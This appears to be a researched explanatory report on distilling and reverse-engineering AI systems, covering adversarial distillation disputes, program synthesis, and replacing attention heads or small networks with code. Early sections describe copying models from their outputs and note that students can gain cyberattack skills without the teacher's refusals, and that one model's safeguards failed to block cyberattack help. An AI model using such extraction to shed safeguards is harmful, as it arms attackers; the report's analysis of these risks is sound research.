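In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader charges in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, which is hard to accept as written because R1 came out in early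 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until that August.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide and said some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that Moonshot had already denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Both governments accept the technique itself as legitimate, but they disagree about permission and about how much of the accused companies' progress came from distillation.

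### Visible answers and exact reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider may show users only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a study of how much this hidden reasoning helps in copying a model. Every training run began with the same pretrained student. Some runs used only what a user would normally see: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with software tools. Others also used the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI then compared the students' skill at cybersecurity tasks.

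After the initial training on the teacher's data, students given the teacher's exact reasoning usually did better than those trained on its visible outputs. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after further training, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested. With less, the students trained on visible outputs did better. OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The support for this is modest, because the advantage depended on the computing available and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private. Visible outputs can still be used for training when the reasoning is hidden.

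### Skills without safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a student can gain a teacher's skills without its safeguards. This is plausible because a builder who asks only coding questions will collect few refusals, so the student will have few examples from which to learn when to refuse. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are also separate from the model, and training on ordinary answers does not reproduce them.

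A study by CTGT, which sells AI models for finance, offers some evidence that a student model can learn from a teacher without acquiring its restrictions. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained US models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on topics sensitive in China than on matched topics. The students improved at finance, but their censorship stayed at the level of the US model they started from. A model trained on its own outputs reached the same finance score, so the Chinese teacher may not have been needed for the improvement.

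Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to infer copying from a finished model. British and US government institutes found that its safeguards did not block requests for help with cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The model scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. One might expect a distilled copy to have weaker skills and ineffective safeguards, but an independently trained model could have both too.

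Other properties can change unintentionally. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites research in which distillation altered a model's social biases in ways that ordinary performance scores did not reveal. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that some students kept their teacher's accuracy but not its patterns of reasoning. A builder who cares about refusals or equal treatment therefore has to test the student for them directly, even if it answers most questions as the teacher would.

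## Synthesising a program from inputs and outputs

A student network can copy many of its teacher's answers, but nobody can read it as a rule. Program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that meets a specification, aims for the same agreement in readable form. Here the specification is a set of input-output pairs collected from the original, which may be a whole system, a controller or one component of a neural network. The builder also chooses a language that defines which programs are allowed, and a way to decide between programs that fit, usually a preference for the shortest:

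find the shortest program p in the language such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every recorded pair (xᵢ, yᵢ)

A program can also apply a rule to unrecorded cases more reliably than a network can. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained several neural methods on examples of sequences shifted by one to five places. The existing methods got every shift of that size right, but at most 3% of shifts of six to ten places. A line of code that shifts a sequence by k places works for any k. But somebody has to design the programming language, which Macfarlane and colleagues describe as laborious, and a language designed for one subject may not suit another.

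### Searching a small language

Suppose the builder allows two kinds of test on a loan applicant, "income above c" and "debt ratio below d", and lets programs join tests with "and" or "or". If c is a whole number from 1 to 99 and d runs from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, there are 198 programs with one test, about 39,000 with two and about 15 million with three. The builder has four of the lender's decisions, all on applicants who happen to be close to the thresholds.

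| Income | Debt ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | refused |
| 41 | 0.30 | approved |
| 60 | 0.49 | approved |
| 60 | 0.50 | refused |

The search begins with the shortest programs. The 198 one-test programs produce only six different patterns of decisions on these four applicants. For instance, every income threshold from 41 to 59 refuses the first two applicants and approves the other two. The search keeps one program for each pattern and drops the rest, because programs with the same pattern are interchangeable on these examples. Researchers call this pruning by observational equivalence.

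None of the six patterns matches the lender's, so the search moves on to programs with two tests. The six remaining programs form 15 pairs, and joining each pair with "and" or "or" gives 30 combinations instead of 39,000. Only "income above 40 and debt ratio below 0.5" fits. The search would also stay manageable for longer programs, because four yes-or-no decisions can form only 16 patterns. But that limit doubles with each added example, so pruning becomes less effective as examples are added.

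The examples also limit how well the pruning works. "Income above 98" and "income above 70" both refuse all four applicants, so the search keeps at most one of them. When a new decision arrives, the builder has to run the programs again and regroup them.

### The counterexample loop

The rule the search found fits all four decisions, and so does the same rule with "or income above 98" added. The search prefers short programs, so it selects the first. To check that choice, the builder looks for a distinguishing input, one on which the two programs give different outputs. The builder can find one without querying the lender, by reading and running both programs. They differ only when income is above 98 and the debt ratio is 0.5 or more, so the builder asks the lender about an applicant with an income of 99 and a debt ratio of 0.7. The lender approves the applicant, which shows that the shorter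 program is wrong.

Random queries would have taken 100 attempts on average to reach such an applicant, but comparing the two programs leads straight to one.

The builder adds the approval to the examples and searches again. This loop of proposing a program, finding a counterexample and proposing another resembles Angluin's L*. Both share a weakness, since querying a black box cannot confirm that a proposal is correct.

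With five examples, no two-test program fits. The three-test programs that fit all make the same decisions as "income above 40 and debt ratio below 0.5, or income above c", where c is anywhere from 60 to 98. That leaves 39 candidates. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, rank possible questions by their pruning power, which is the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would eliminate:

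power(x) = min over answers y of [ share of candidates P with P(x) ≠ y ]

At a debt ratio of 0.7, a query with an income of 80 has a power of 19/39, or 49%. A query with an income of 97 has a power of 2/39, or 5%. If the builder always makes the most powerful query, six more queries are enough to place the threshold at 98.

The loop ends when no input can separate the remaining programs, but this rules out alternatives only among the programs considered. A longer program that also approved incomes above 90 with debt ratios below 0.6 would have matched the system's outputs on all of these queries.

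Some programs need a neural network to read their inputs, for example to find the objects in a photograph. A single misreading can make the right program appear to contradict an example. Barnaby and colleagues' tool lets the network return several likely readings and keeps any program that fits the examples under at least one of them. The user answers questions by giving either the correct output or the correct reading. The tool found the intended program on 98% of 112 tasks, with 4.9 rounds of questions on average, while earlier methods found it on at most 65%.

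### When no program fits

If the builder's language has "and" but not "or", no program fits all five loan decisions. The same happens when the original answers at random some of the time, or when someone has recorded an answer wrongly. The builder then has to accept some errors, and can weigh them against length:

score = disagreement + λ · number of tests

The synthesiser selects the program with the lowest score, and λ is the amount each test adds to that score. The best programs with zero, one, two and three tests disagree with the lender on 31%, 21%, 1% and 0% of applicants, the same as the decision trees with one to four leaves. The full three-test rule has the lowest score when λ is below 1%, the two-test rule when λ is between 1% and 15%, and the program that refuses everyone when λ is above 15%. A λ high enough to exclude rules that merely fit noise may therefore also remove the lender's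 real exception.

Finding the program with the best score takes more work than finding one that fits perfectly, because one mismatch no longer rules a program out and the search cannot stop at the first program that does well. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024) deal with this in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* by ruling out whole ranges of thresholds at once. In their example, a program labels video frames of two mice as "sniffing" if the distance between the mice is at most θ. The mice are not sniffing in a frame where the distance is 101, but they are sniffing in one where it is 65.

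For any θ from 0 to 50, the program gets the first frame right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. For θ from 50 to 100, the accuracy could be as high as 100%, so the algorithm explores this range first. It splits the range at 75 and finds that every θ from 75 to 100 gets both frames right. It can stop there, because no other range can do better. The program this method returns is the best in the language on the recorded examples, though not necessarily on new ones.

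### Formulas

When the original system returns numbers, the program can be a formula. Symbolic regression searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression fixes the form in advance. A common method keeps a population of formulas, alters or recombines their parts, fits the numbers in each new formula, and retains the formulas that best balance low error with short length.

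The second lender, whose log-odds of approval are 0.05 · income − 4 · debt ratio − 1, shows what the search for a form adds. Three queries were enough for a builder who knew that the log-odds were a weighted sum. A builder who does not know this has to consider other forms, such as

log-odds = 0.05 · income − 4 · debt ratio − 1 + k · income · debt ratio

In each of the three queries, the income or the debt ratio was 0, so the last term vanished and any value of k fits them. For an income of 100 and a debt ratio of 1, the formula gives log-odds of 100k. The lender returns a probability of 0.5, which means log-odds of 0, so k is 0.

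*Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (D'Ambrogio, Grohn et al., 2026) uses symbolic regression to study how people decide whether to keep looking for information. Twenty participants had to pick which of two patches held more red dots, and could spend time uncovering more dots before choosing. The researchers fitted a model of these choices in which a small neural network estimated the value of looking further. On simulated participants whose true valuations were known, the network's estimates correlated with those valuations at above 0.95.

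Symbolic regression then reduced the network to a formula with four parameters. In the formula, the value of looking at a patch depends mainly on how much of it the person has already seen compared with the other patch. The formula predicted people's choices better than standard models did, and it also predicted choices well in data from a separate experiment. The formula is a surrogate for a network that is a surrogate for the participants, so errors can enter at either step.

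### Language models as proposers

Symbolic regression and older synthesis methods search a library of operations that someone has put together by hand. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, point out that the library makes the search manageable but limits what it can express. Ordinary symbolic regression also cannot be applied directly to a system with a hidden memory. A language model can write programs in Python, memory included, and the builder can put it inside a loop:

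1. The builder shows the language model some earlier programs with their scores and asks it to improve one.
2. A computer runs the new program and fits its numerical parameters to part of the data.
3. The computer scores the program on pairs that it held back from the fitting.
4. Programs with high scores are more likely to appear in later prompts.

The score depends on what the program does when it runs, so a poor suggestion from the language model only wastes computing time. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds steps that reject logically invalid programs and remove redundant parameters. But a loop like this may run for 100,000 steps, so the final test needs data that the loop didn't use.

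Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, applied such a loop to the choices of three species in a reward-learning task. For each species, the programs it found outperformed the best models that scientists had written by hand. Kasenberg and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, extended the work to five datasets, one each from people, monkeys and fruit flies and two from rats. In every experiment, the subject chose repeatedly between options that paid different rewards. A program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. Its score is the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the choices the subject actually made:

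score = exp( (1/n) · Σ ln p(choice made) )

The researchers ran the search on half of the subjects and tested the resulting programs on the other half. The best-fitting programs did about as well as recurrent neural networks, with an average difference of 0.05 percentage points. They were significantly better on three datasets and 0.9 points worse on the human one. Their advantage on the monkey dataset means little, because the network there did worse than even the hand-written model, probably for lack of data.

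These programs were hard to read. They had 2.7 times as many lines as the hand-written models and 12.7 times the Halstead effort, a rough estimate of the work needed to understand a piece of code:

effort = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂) · (η₁ / 2) · (N₂ / η₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands in the program, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The simple loan rule has an effort of 29, and adding "or income above 98" raises it to 84.

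In a second stage, the language model simplified the programs. Kasenberg and colleagues discarded any simplified program that lost too much of the best program's lead over the hand-written model. They set three different limits on this loss.

| Share of the lead a program had to keep | Effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How well the researchers could understand it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully |
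| 75% | 14% | fully, with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | readily |

The programs in the last row were simpler than the hand-written models, and the example the researchers show fits on one page. Of the 58 programs they found, 54 still predicted choices significantly better than the hand-written models. The loop produced some programs that match a neural network and different ones that people can easily read.

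Readable code can still be misleading. In the human experiment, the programs appeared at first to adjust the value of a chosen option gradually after each reward. When the researchers automatically removed parts of the code, they found that the latest reward could overwrite the old value. The values of the other options drifted towards the average of recent rewards. Together, these rules imply that the latest reward makes people repeat a choice, while earlier rewards make them switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern and found it, which supports the program, although they found it in the same dataset that the search had used.

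### Language models as the black box

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a similar loop to write programs that predict how language models play rock-paper-scissors. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 simple bots, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. The researchers compared these with 129,087 choices by 411 people who had played the same bots.

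The programs predicted the choices of people and of GPT OSS 120B about as well as a recurrent network did, and predicted those of the other three models better. Wang and colleagues suspect the network overfitted. For each player, the search found many programs of different complexity with similar scores. The researchers studied the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best.

In the programs chosen for people and for GPT OSS 120B, the player counts how often the opponent makes each move. In those for the two Gemini models, the player uses a three-by-three table to track how often each move follows each previous one, and the program for GPT 5.1 adds a third dimension to the table. This would explain why the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 beat the bots more often than people did. But after refitting, each of these three models' programs predicted the other two models' play with a loss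 of at most 0.017, so the scores are weak evidence that GPT 5.1 uses a bigger table than the Gemini models. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses.

The programs for rock-paper-scissors only have to predict probabilities. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that reproduce particular wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers already had a correct program for each puzzle. For each wrong answer, they asked a language model for 15 sets of edits to the correct program, ran the edited versions, and kept those that produced that answer. On all but the smallest grids, they allowed up to two mismatched cells.

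Edits by a language model reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. They also reproduced 51 to 63% of the wrong answers from two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. For half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues also generated every possible change to a single line, about 16.7 million programs, and spent 16 hours running them on 52 processor cores. These programs reproduced 26% of people's wrong attempts, compared with 52% for the language model's edits on the same puzzles. The editing model did better mainly because it could change several lines at once, where there are too many combinations to enumerate.

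These matches are weaker evidence than the rock-paper-scissors scores. Each program had to reproduce only one answer, and the language model saw that answer before proposing the edits. For about 77% of the human attempts that the method reproduced, the program failed on every example pair in the puzzle. If people followed those rules, they chose rules that none of the examples supported. The edits also could not make a program longer, so a builder who started from the simple loan rule could not use them to add the exception for high incomes.

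### Many programs that fit

The main objection to all these results is that a readable program may be only one of many that fit. LeGris and colleagues measured the problem by creating 148 wrong answers from programs they had altered, so they knew the cause of each. Their method found programs that reproduced all but one of the answers. They then had a language model classify each program it found by type of error, such as a missing step or a wrongly chosen colour. The classification was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 85% when the language model classified the altered programs directly. LeGris and colleagues attribute the gap almost entirely to programs that give the same output but are written differently.

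As with trees, the greater concern is rival programs that differ on untried inputs. Preferring short programs helps, because there are fewer of them and so fewer chances of a lucky fit. If a search through N programs finds one that matches n random queries, then with 95% confidence it disagrees with the original on at most ln(20N)/n of inputs. With 300 queries, this bound is 4.5% for the 39,000 two-test loan programs and 6.5% for the 15 million three-test programs, compared with 1% for a program fixed in advance or tested on fresh queries. Queries chosen to separate rival programs do not count towards n, because they are not random. None of this is a reason to think the original is simple.

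When a language model writes the candidates, the number of possible programs is practically unlimited, so only a fresh test gives a useful bound. The language model also draws on what scientists have already written. Kasenberg and colleagues' programs contain variables with names like "learning rate", which make a program look like an explanation even if nothing in the original system corresponds to them. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in using language models from one family both to propose the programs and to classify the errors.

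Kasenberg and colleagues regard new experiments as the real test of their programs, such as searching the brain for the variables the programs contain. New evidence is usually easier to get when the system being modelled is a machine. For example, to decide between two programs that predict GPT 5.1's moves equally well, a researcher could write a new bot against which the programs predict different moves, and have GPT 5.1 play it.

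## Replacing parts of a neural network with code

The programs in the previous section imitate a whole system from the outside. A researcher who can also record the values inside a neural network can treat one component as a black box, collect its inputs and outputs, and write a program that imitates it. The researcher can then replace the component with the program, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see how much the final output changes.

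Suppose the lender's exception for incomes above 98 is a separate module that outputs yes or no. A recording of its outputs would show what the module does, and one line of code could replace it. The right line would change no decisions. A wrong line, such as "income above 99", would change only 0.5% of them, but that is half as many as deleting the module would change. A builder therefore has to compare how many decisions a replacement changes with how many deletion changes.

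### What an attention head computes

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced components called attention heads in language models. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a text, and an attention head lets each token take in information from other tokens. The head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a "query" and a "key", compares every query with every key, and turns the results into weights:

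A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each row of A shows how one token's attention is divided across tokens. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT it can attend in both directions. The head then uses another learned matrix to compute a "value" for each token and gives each token the average of these values, weighted by its row of A.

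The programs replace only the table A and leave the learned values in place. In the version of GPT-2 with 144 heads, computing A for a quarter of the heads uses about 3.5 million of the model's roughly 124 million parameters, or just under 3%.

### How a language model wrote the programs

Hayes and colleagues ran four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the weights in every head. For each head, they gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the largest 2.5% of the weights and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the whole table of weights. They ran it, showed Claude the sentences on which the function had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on new sentences. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, and cost about $150.

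*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives three examples of programs for attention patterns. One puts each token's weight on the next token. Another finds the grammatical links in the sentence and divides each word's weight equally among the words linked to it. The third divides each token's weight among the later punctuation marks. All three can put weight on later tokens, so they would suit BERT but not the other models.

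Such code is short partly because it relies on other software. The programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library, to find grammatical links, and spaCy's parser is itself a trained model. A reader can see that a program uses these links but not how the parser finds them.

### Scoring the overlap

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by comparing its table, Â, with the head's real one:

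overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens. The score is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. In an invented example, a head processes "The dog barked" and a program always attends to the first token.

| Token | Weights in the head | Weights in the program |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 on "The" | 1 on "The" |
| dog | 0.8 on "The", 0.2 on "dog" | 1 on "The" |
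| barked | 0.7 on "The", 0.2 on "dog", 0.1 on "barked" | 1 on "The" |

The smaller weights add up to 2.5 and the larger ones to 3.5, so the overlap is 71%. But the program reproduces nothing that distinguishes this head from others that attend mostly to the first token.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues then searched the programs written for all the heads in the same model and picked the one with the highest overlap. They compared a head's own program with this best match in GPT-2 and TinyLlama only.

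| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Mean overlap of the best program (main text) | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Mean overlap of the best program (appendix) | 61% | 67% | – |
| Mean overlap of the head's own program | 46% | 28% | – |
| Heads whose best program was written for another head | 95.8% | 99.9% | – |

An overlap of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place, and an overlap of 79% means about 88%. But the main text and the appendix give different means for the same models, and Hayes and colleagues do not explain why. The improvements they report over the heads' own programs, 15 and 39 percentage points, match the appendix. In the appendix, they also describe Llama-3B's scores as "generally moderate", although its mean is the highest in the main text. The main-text figures are therefore best read as optimistic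 estimates.

The best programs did much better than random or uniform attention. Hayes and colleagues did not include a program that always attends to the first token among their baselines. That would have been a more informative comparison, since programs that mostly do this were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads.

### The cost of replacing a quarter of the heads

To find out whether the programs preserve what the heads do, Hayes and colleagues put them into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is

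perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(actual next token) )

Replacing a quarter of the attention heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A 16% increase would raise that to 11.6 and cut the typical probability of the right token by about 14%.

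The individual models could differ greatly, since rises of 4%, 4% and 40% would also average 16%. Hayes and colleagues show each model's results only as a curve, without stating the size of the rise. The conditions were also favourable, because these heads were the easiest quarter to imitate and the test drew on the same collection of stories used to develop the programs.

The language model had sorted the library of programs into six categories. In one of two controls, the researchers replaced each head with a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The categories overlapped more than the researchers' own standard allowed, so some of the wrong programs may have been nearly right. Clearly wrong ones would probably have raised perplexity further.

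That control shows that a wrong program is harmful, but not that a right one is better than deleting the head. A wrong program can feed irrelevant information into the rest of the network, even through a head that normally contributes very little. In the other, more demanding control, Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads in the same order by setting their outputs to zero, and compared the rise in perplexity.

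In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion did more harm than the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone, and the programs did better only after that. One way to express the comparison is

share recovered = 1 − (rise with programs) / (rise with deletion)

If deleting heads raises perplexity by 20% and replacing them with programs raises it by 5%, the programs recover 75% of what the heads contributed. For the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, the programs recover about 0%.

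### Heads that do very little

Hayes and colleagues think most of these early heads in TinyLlama are attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and many heads have learned to put the surplus weight on the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many such heads are of limited use. It adds that removing the special token at the start of the text can still seriously harm the model, so the token may matter even if some of the heads that attend to it do not.

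A program for a sink head is easy to write and has a high overlap, so the replacement order begins with heads that the model hardly needs. This also weakens the study's finding that replacing a head harms the model less when its program has a higher overlap. Part of that pattern could arise because the model has less need for the heads that are easiest to describe.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) looks for inactive heads separately in each run of a model instead of removing heads permanently. A head might therefore be inactive on simple stories but active on a contract or code. If so, finding that its replacement barely affects performance on TinyStories would be poor evidence about its role elsewhere.

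Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on other material, using six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. They found no significant drop in scores with up to 30 or 40% of the heads replaced, and concluded that the programs "almost completely" capture the function of that many heads. The deletion control does not support this for two of the models. Deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each set also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

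Replacing heads with wrong programs again did much more damage than deleting them. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, TinyLlama did about as well as guessing, scoring 25.5% on SciQ (four options per question) and 48% on PIQA (two options).

### Whether the programs explain the heads

The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are evidence that the programs preserve something useful. They also show that code can replace part of what a head does in a trained language model without ruining the model. But they are not enough to show that the programs explain the heads.

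The program the language model wrote for a head was rarely the best one available. It was the best for six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704, while choosing programs at random from each model's library would match about one head per model to its own program. Some programs are probably near-duplicates, so a head's own program might lose only narrowly, but narrow losses can't produce a gap between 28% and 67%. In TinyLlama, the language model mostly failed to describe the heads it was shown.

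The library therefore works more like a set of common patterns than a set of individual explanations. Its best programs may still be good descriptions, since a program that predicts a head's attention on new text describes that head well, whoever wrote the program and for whatever purpose. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that a substantial fraction of heads have overlaps below 60%. A program may also produce the same table as a head by different means, as some other proxies do, for example by parsing the sentence when the head works from the vectors of earlier layers.

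A more convincing test would start with the heads whose deletion does the most harm and measure how much of that harm the programs prevent. It would also compare each program with one that always attends to the first token.

### From a recurrent network to Python

An earlier project replaced whole networks, although very small ones. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, short for Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis, which turns a recurrent network into a Python program. With each item it reads, the network updates its memory h:

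hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current input and yᵢ the current output. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the network's weights. Many sets of weights give identical outputs, because one part of the network can undo a change of scale or direction in another. MIPS uses this freedom to produce as many zeros and whole numbers as it can, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
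3. It records the memory on many examples and looks for separate clusters or a regular grid. For instance, memory values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 lie on a grid with a spacing of 1.5, so MIPS relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network has now become a finite-state machine, an automaton whose rules fit in a lookup table.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

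The second step, simplification, can determine whether the extracted program is readable or useless. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, the extracted program had five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and combined in obscure ways. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and added them.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the recorded memory values formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit is the current output and the other is the carry. With s and t as the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted rules are

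output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds binary numbers from right to left, carrying digits as children learn to do in decimal addition. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, it first adds the right-hand digits, which gives 0 and carries 1. The next pair plus the carry also gives 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, which is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that the code adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which they had tested only on examples.

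MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed, and neither solved 19. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to find the rule from lists of ten numbers, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 sequences at a time. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They claimed only that MIPS solved some tasks a language model had missed, not that it outperformed language models. The result is now of historical interest because the GPT-4 Turbo model dates from January 2024.

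The failures are more useful today. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as those that tracked the most common number in a list, the memory varied continuously and had no separate states to find.

### What followed MIPS

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) handle continuous values by designing a network whose parts are easy to extract. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head learns to copy a single earlier number, and each small arithmetic unit usually receives only two numbers. To identify a head's rule, the researchers check whether it always copies the number a fixed distance back, or always the largest or smallest recent number. For each arithmetic unit, they fit a formula, such as 2u₁ + u₂, to its recorded inputs and outputs. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both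 were tested on, and it also handled continuous values. But it works only on a network built for the purpose, not on an existing language model.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with small GPT-2-style transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror the steps of a transformer. The researchers show that such a transformer can be translated exactly into a version of RASP if a fixed rescaling can replace the input-dependent rescaling in each layer.

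The exact translation is far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. With 12 heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 27 after one layer and 352 after two. At that rate, GPT-2's 12 layers would need about 49 trillion. Huang and colleagues therefore build the program in stages and remove parts that hardly affect the output as they go. They also replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "look at the same token", wherever the program still works.

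They accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program predicts the same token as the network at every position scored during training. For sequences with 20 scored positions and independent errors, this requires about 99.5% agreement per token. The programs that passed include one that counts brackets and one that finds the most common symbol, a task similar to the one on which MIPS failed.

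The method often succeeded on networks that could handle inputs longer than their training inputs, and failed on networks that could not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second group relied on tangled mechanisms that no short program describes. If that is right, a failed extraction may be a sign that the network has not learned a general rule, though they tested this only on small networks and formal tasks.

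## Turning a learned controller into a tree or a program

A controller follows a policy, a rule that maps each situation it observes to an action. The action changes the situation, so a policy partly determines its own next input. This loop makes a policy harder to copy than a classifier like the lender's system, where refusing one applicant doesn't change who applies next. If a surrogate steers a car slightly too far to the left, it soon reaches positions where the original never drove, and the builder has no record of what the original would do there.

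### How errors compound

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the original in a share ε of the situations that the original itself meets. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, a run of T steps would contain Tε of them on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a much weaker guarantee for policies:

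J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can affect. The bound cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

For example, a surrogate driver makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 while it is on the road, and a mistake takes it off the road permanently. In a run of 100 steps, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road, compared with 0.1 if each mistake took it off for only one step. Doubling the run to 200 steps almost quadruples the average, from 4.9 to 18.8.

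### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the missing records by letting the surrogate drive:

1. The builder runs the original, records each situation and action, and trains a first surrogate on them.
2. The builder runs the surrogate and records the situations it gets into.
3. The original is queried on each of these situations, and its answers show what it would have done.
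4. The builder adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new surrogate.
5. The builder repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the surrogate that performs best in validation.

In the driving example, the second round would include views from the left edge of the road, with the original's answer, "steer right". Early surrogates may be so bad that they mostly reach irrelevant situations, so the builder can let the original take some actions in the first few rounds.

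With enough rounds, DAgger guarantees that

J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + u · T · ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error that any policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the original takes over immediately afterwards. If the original can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

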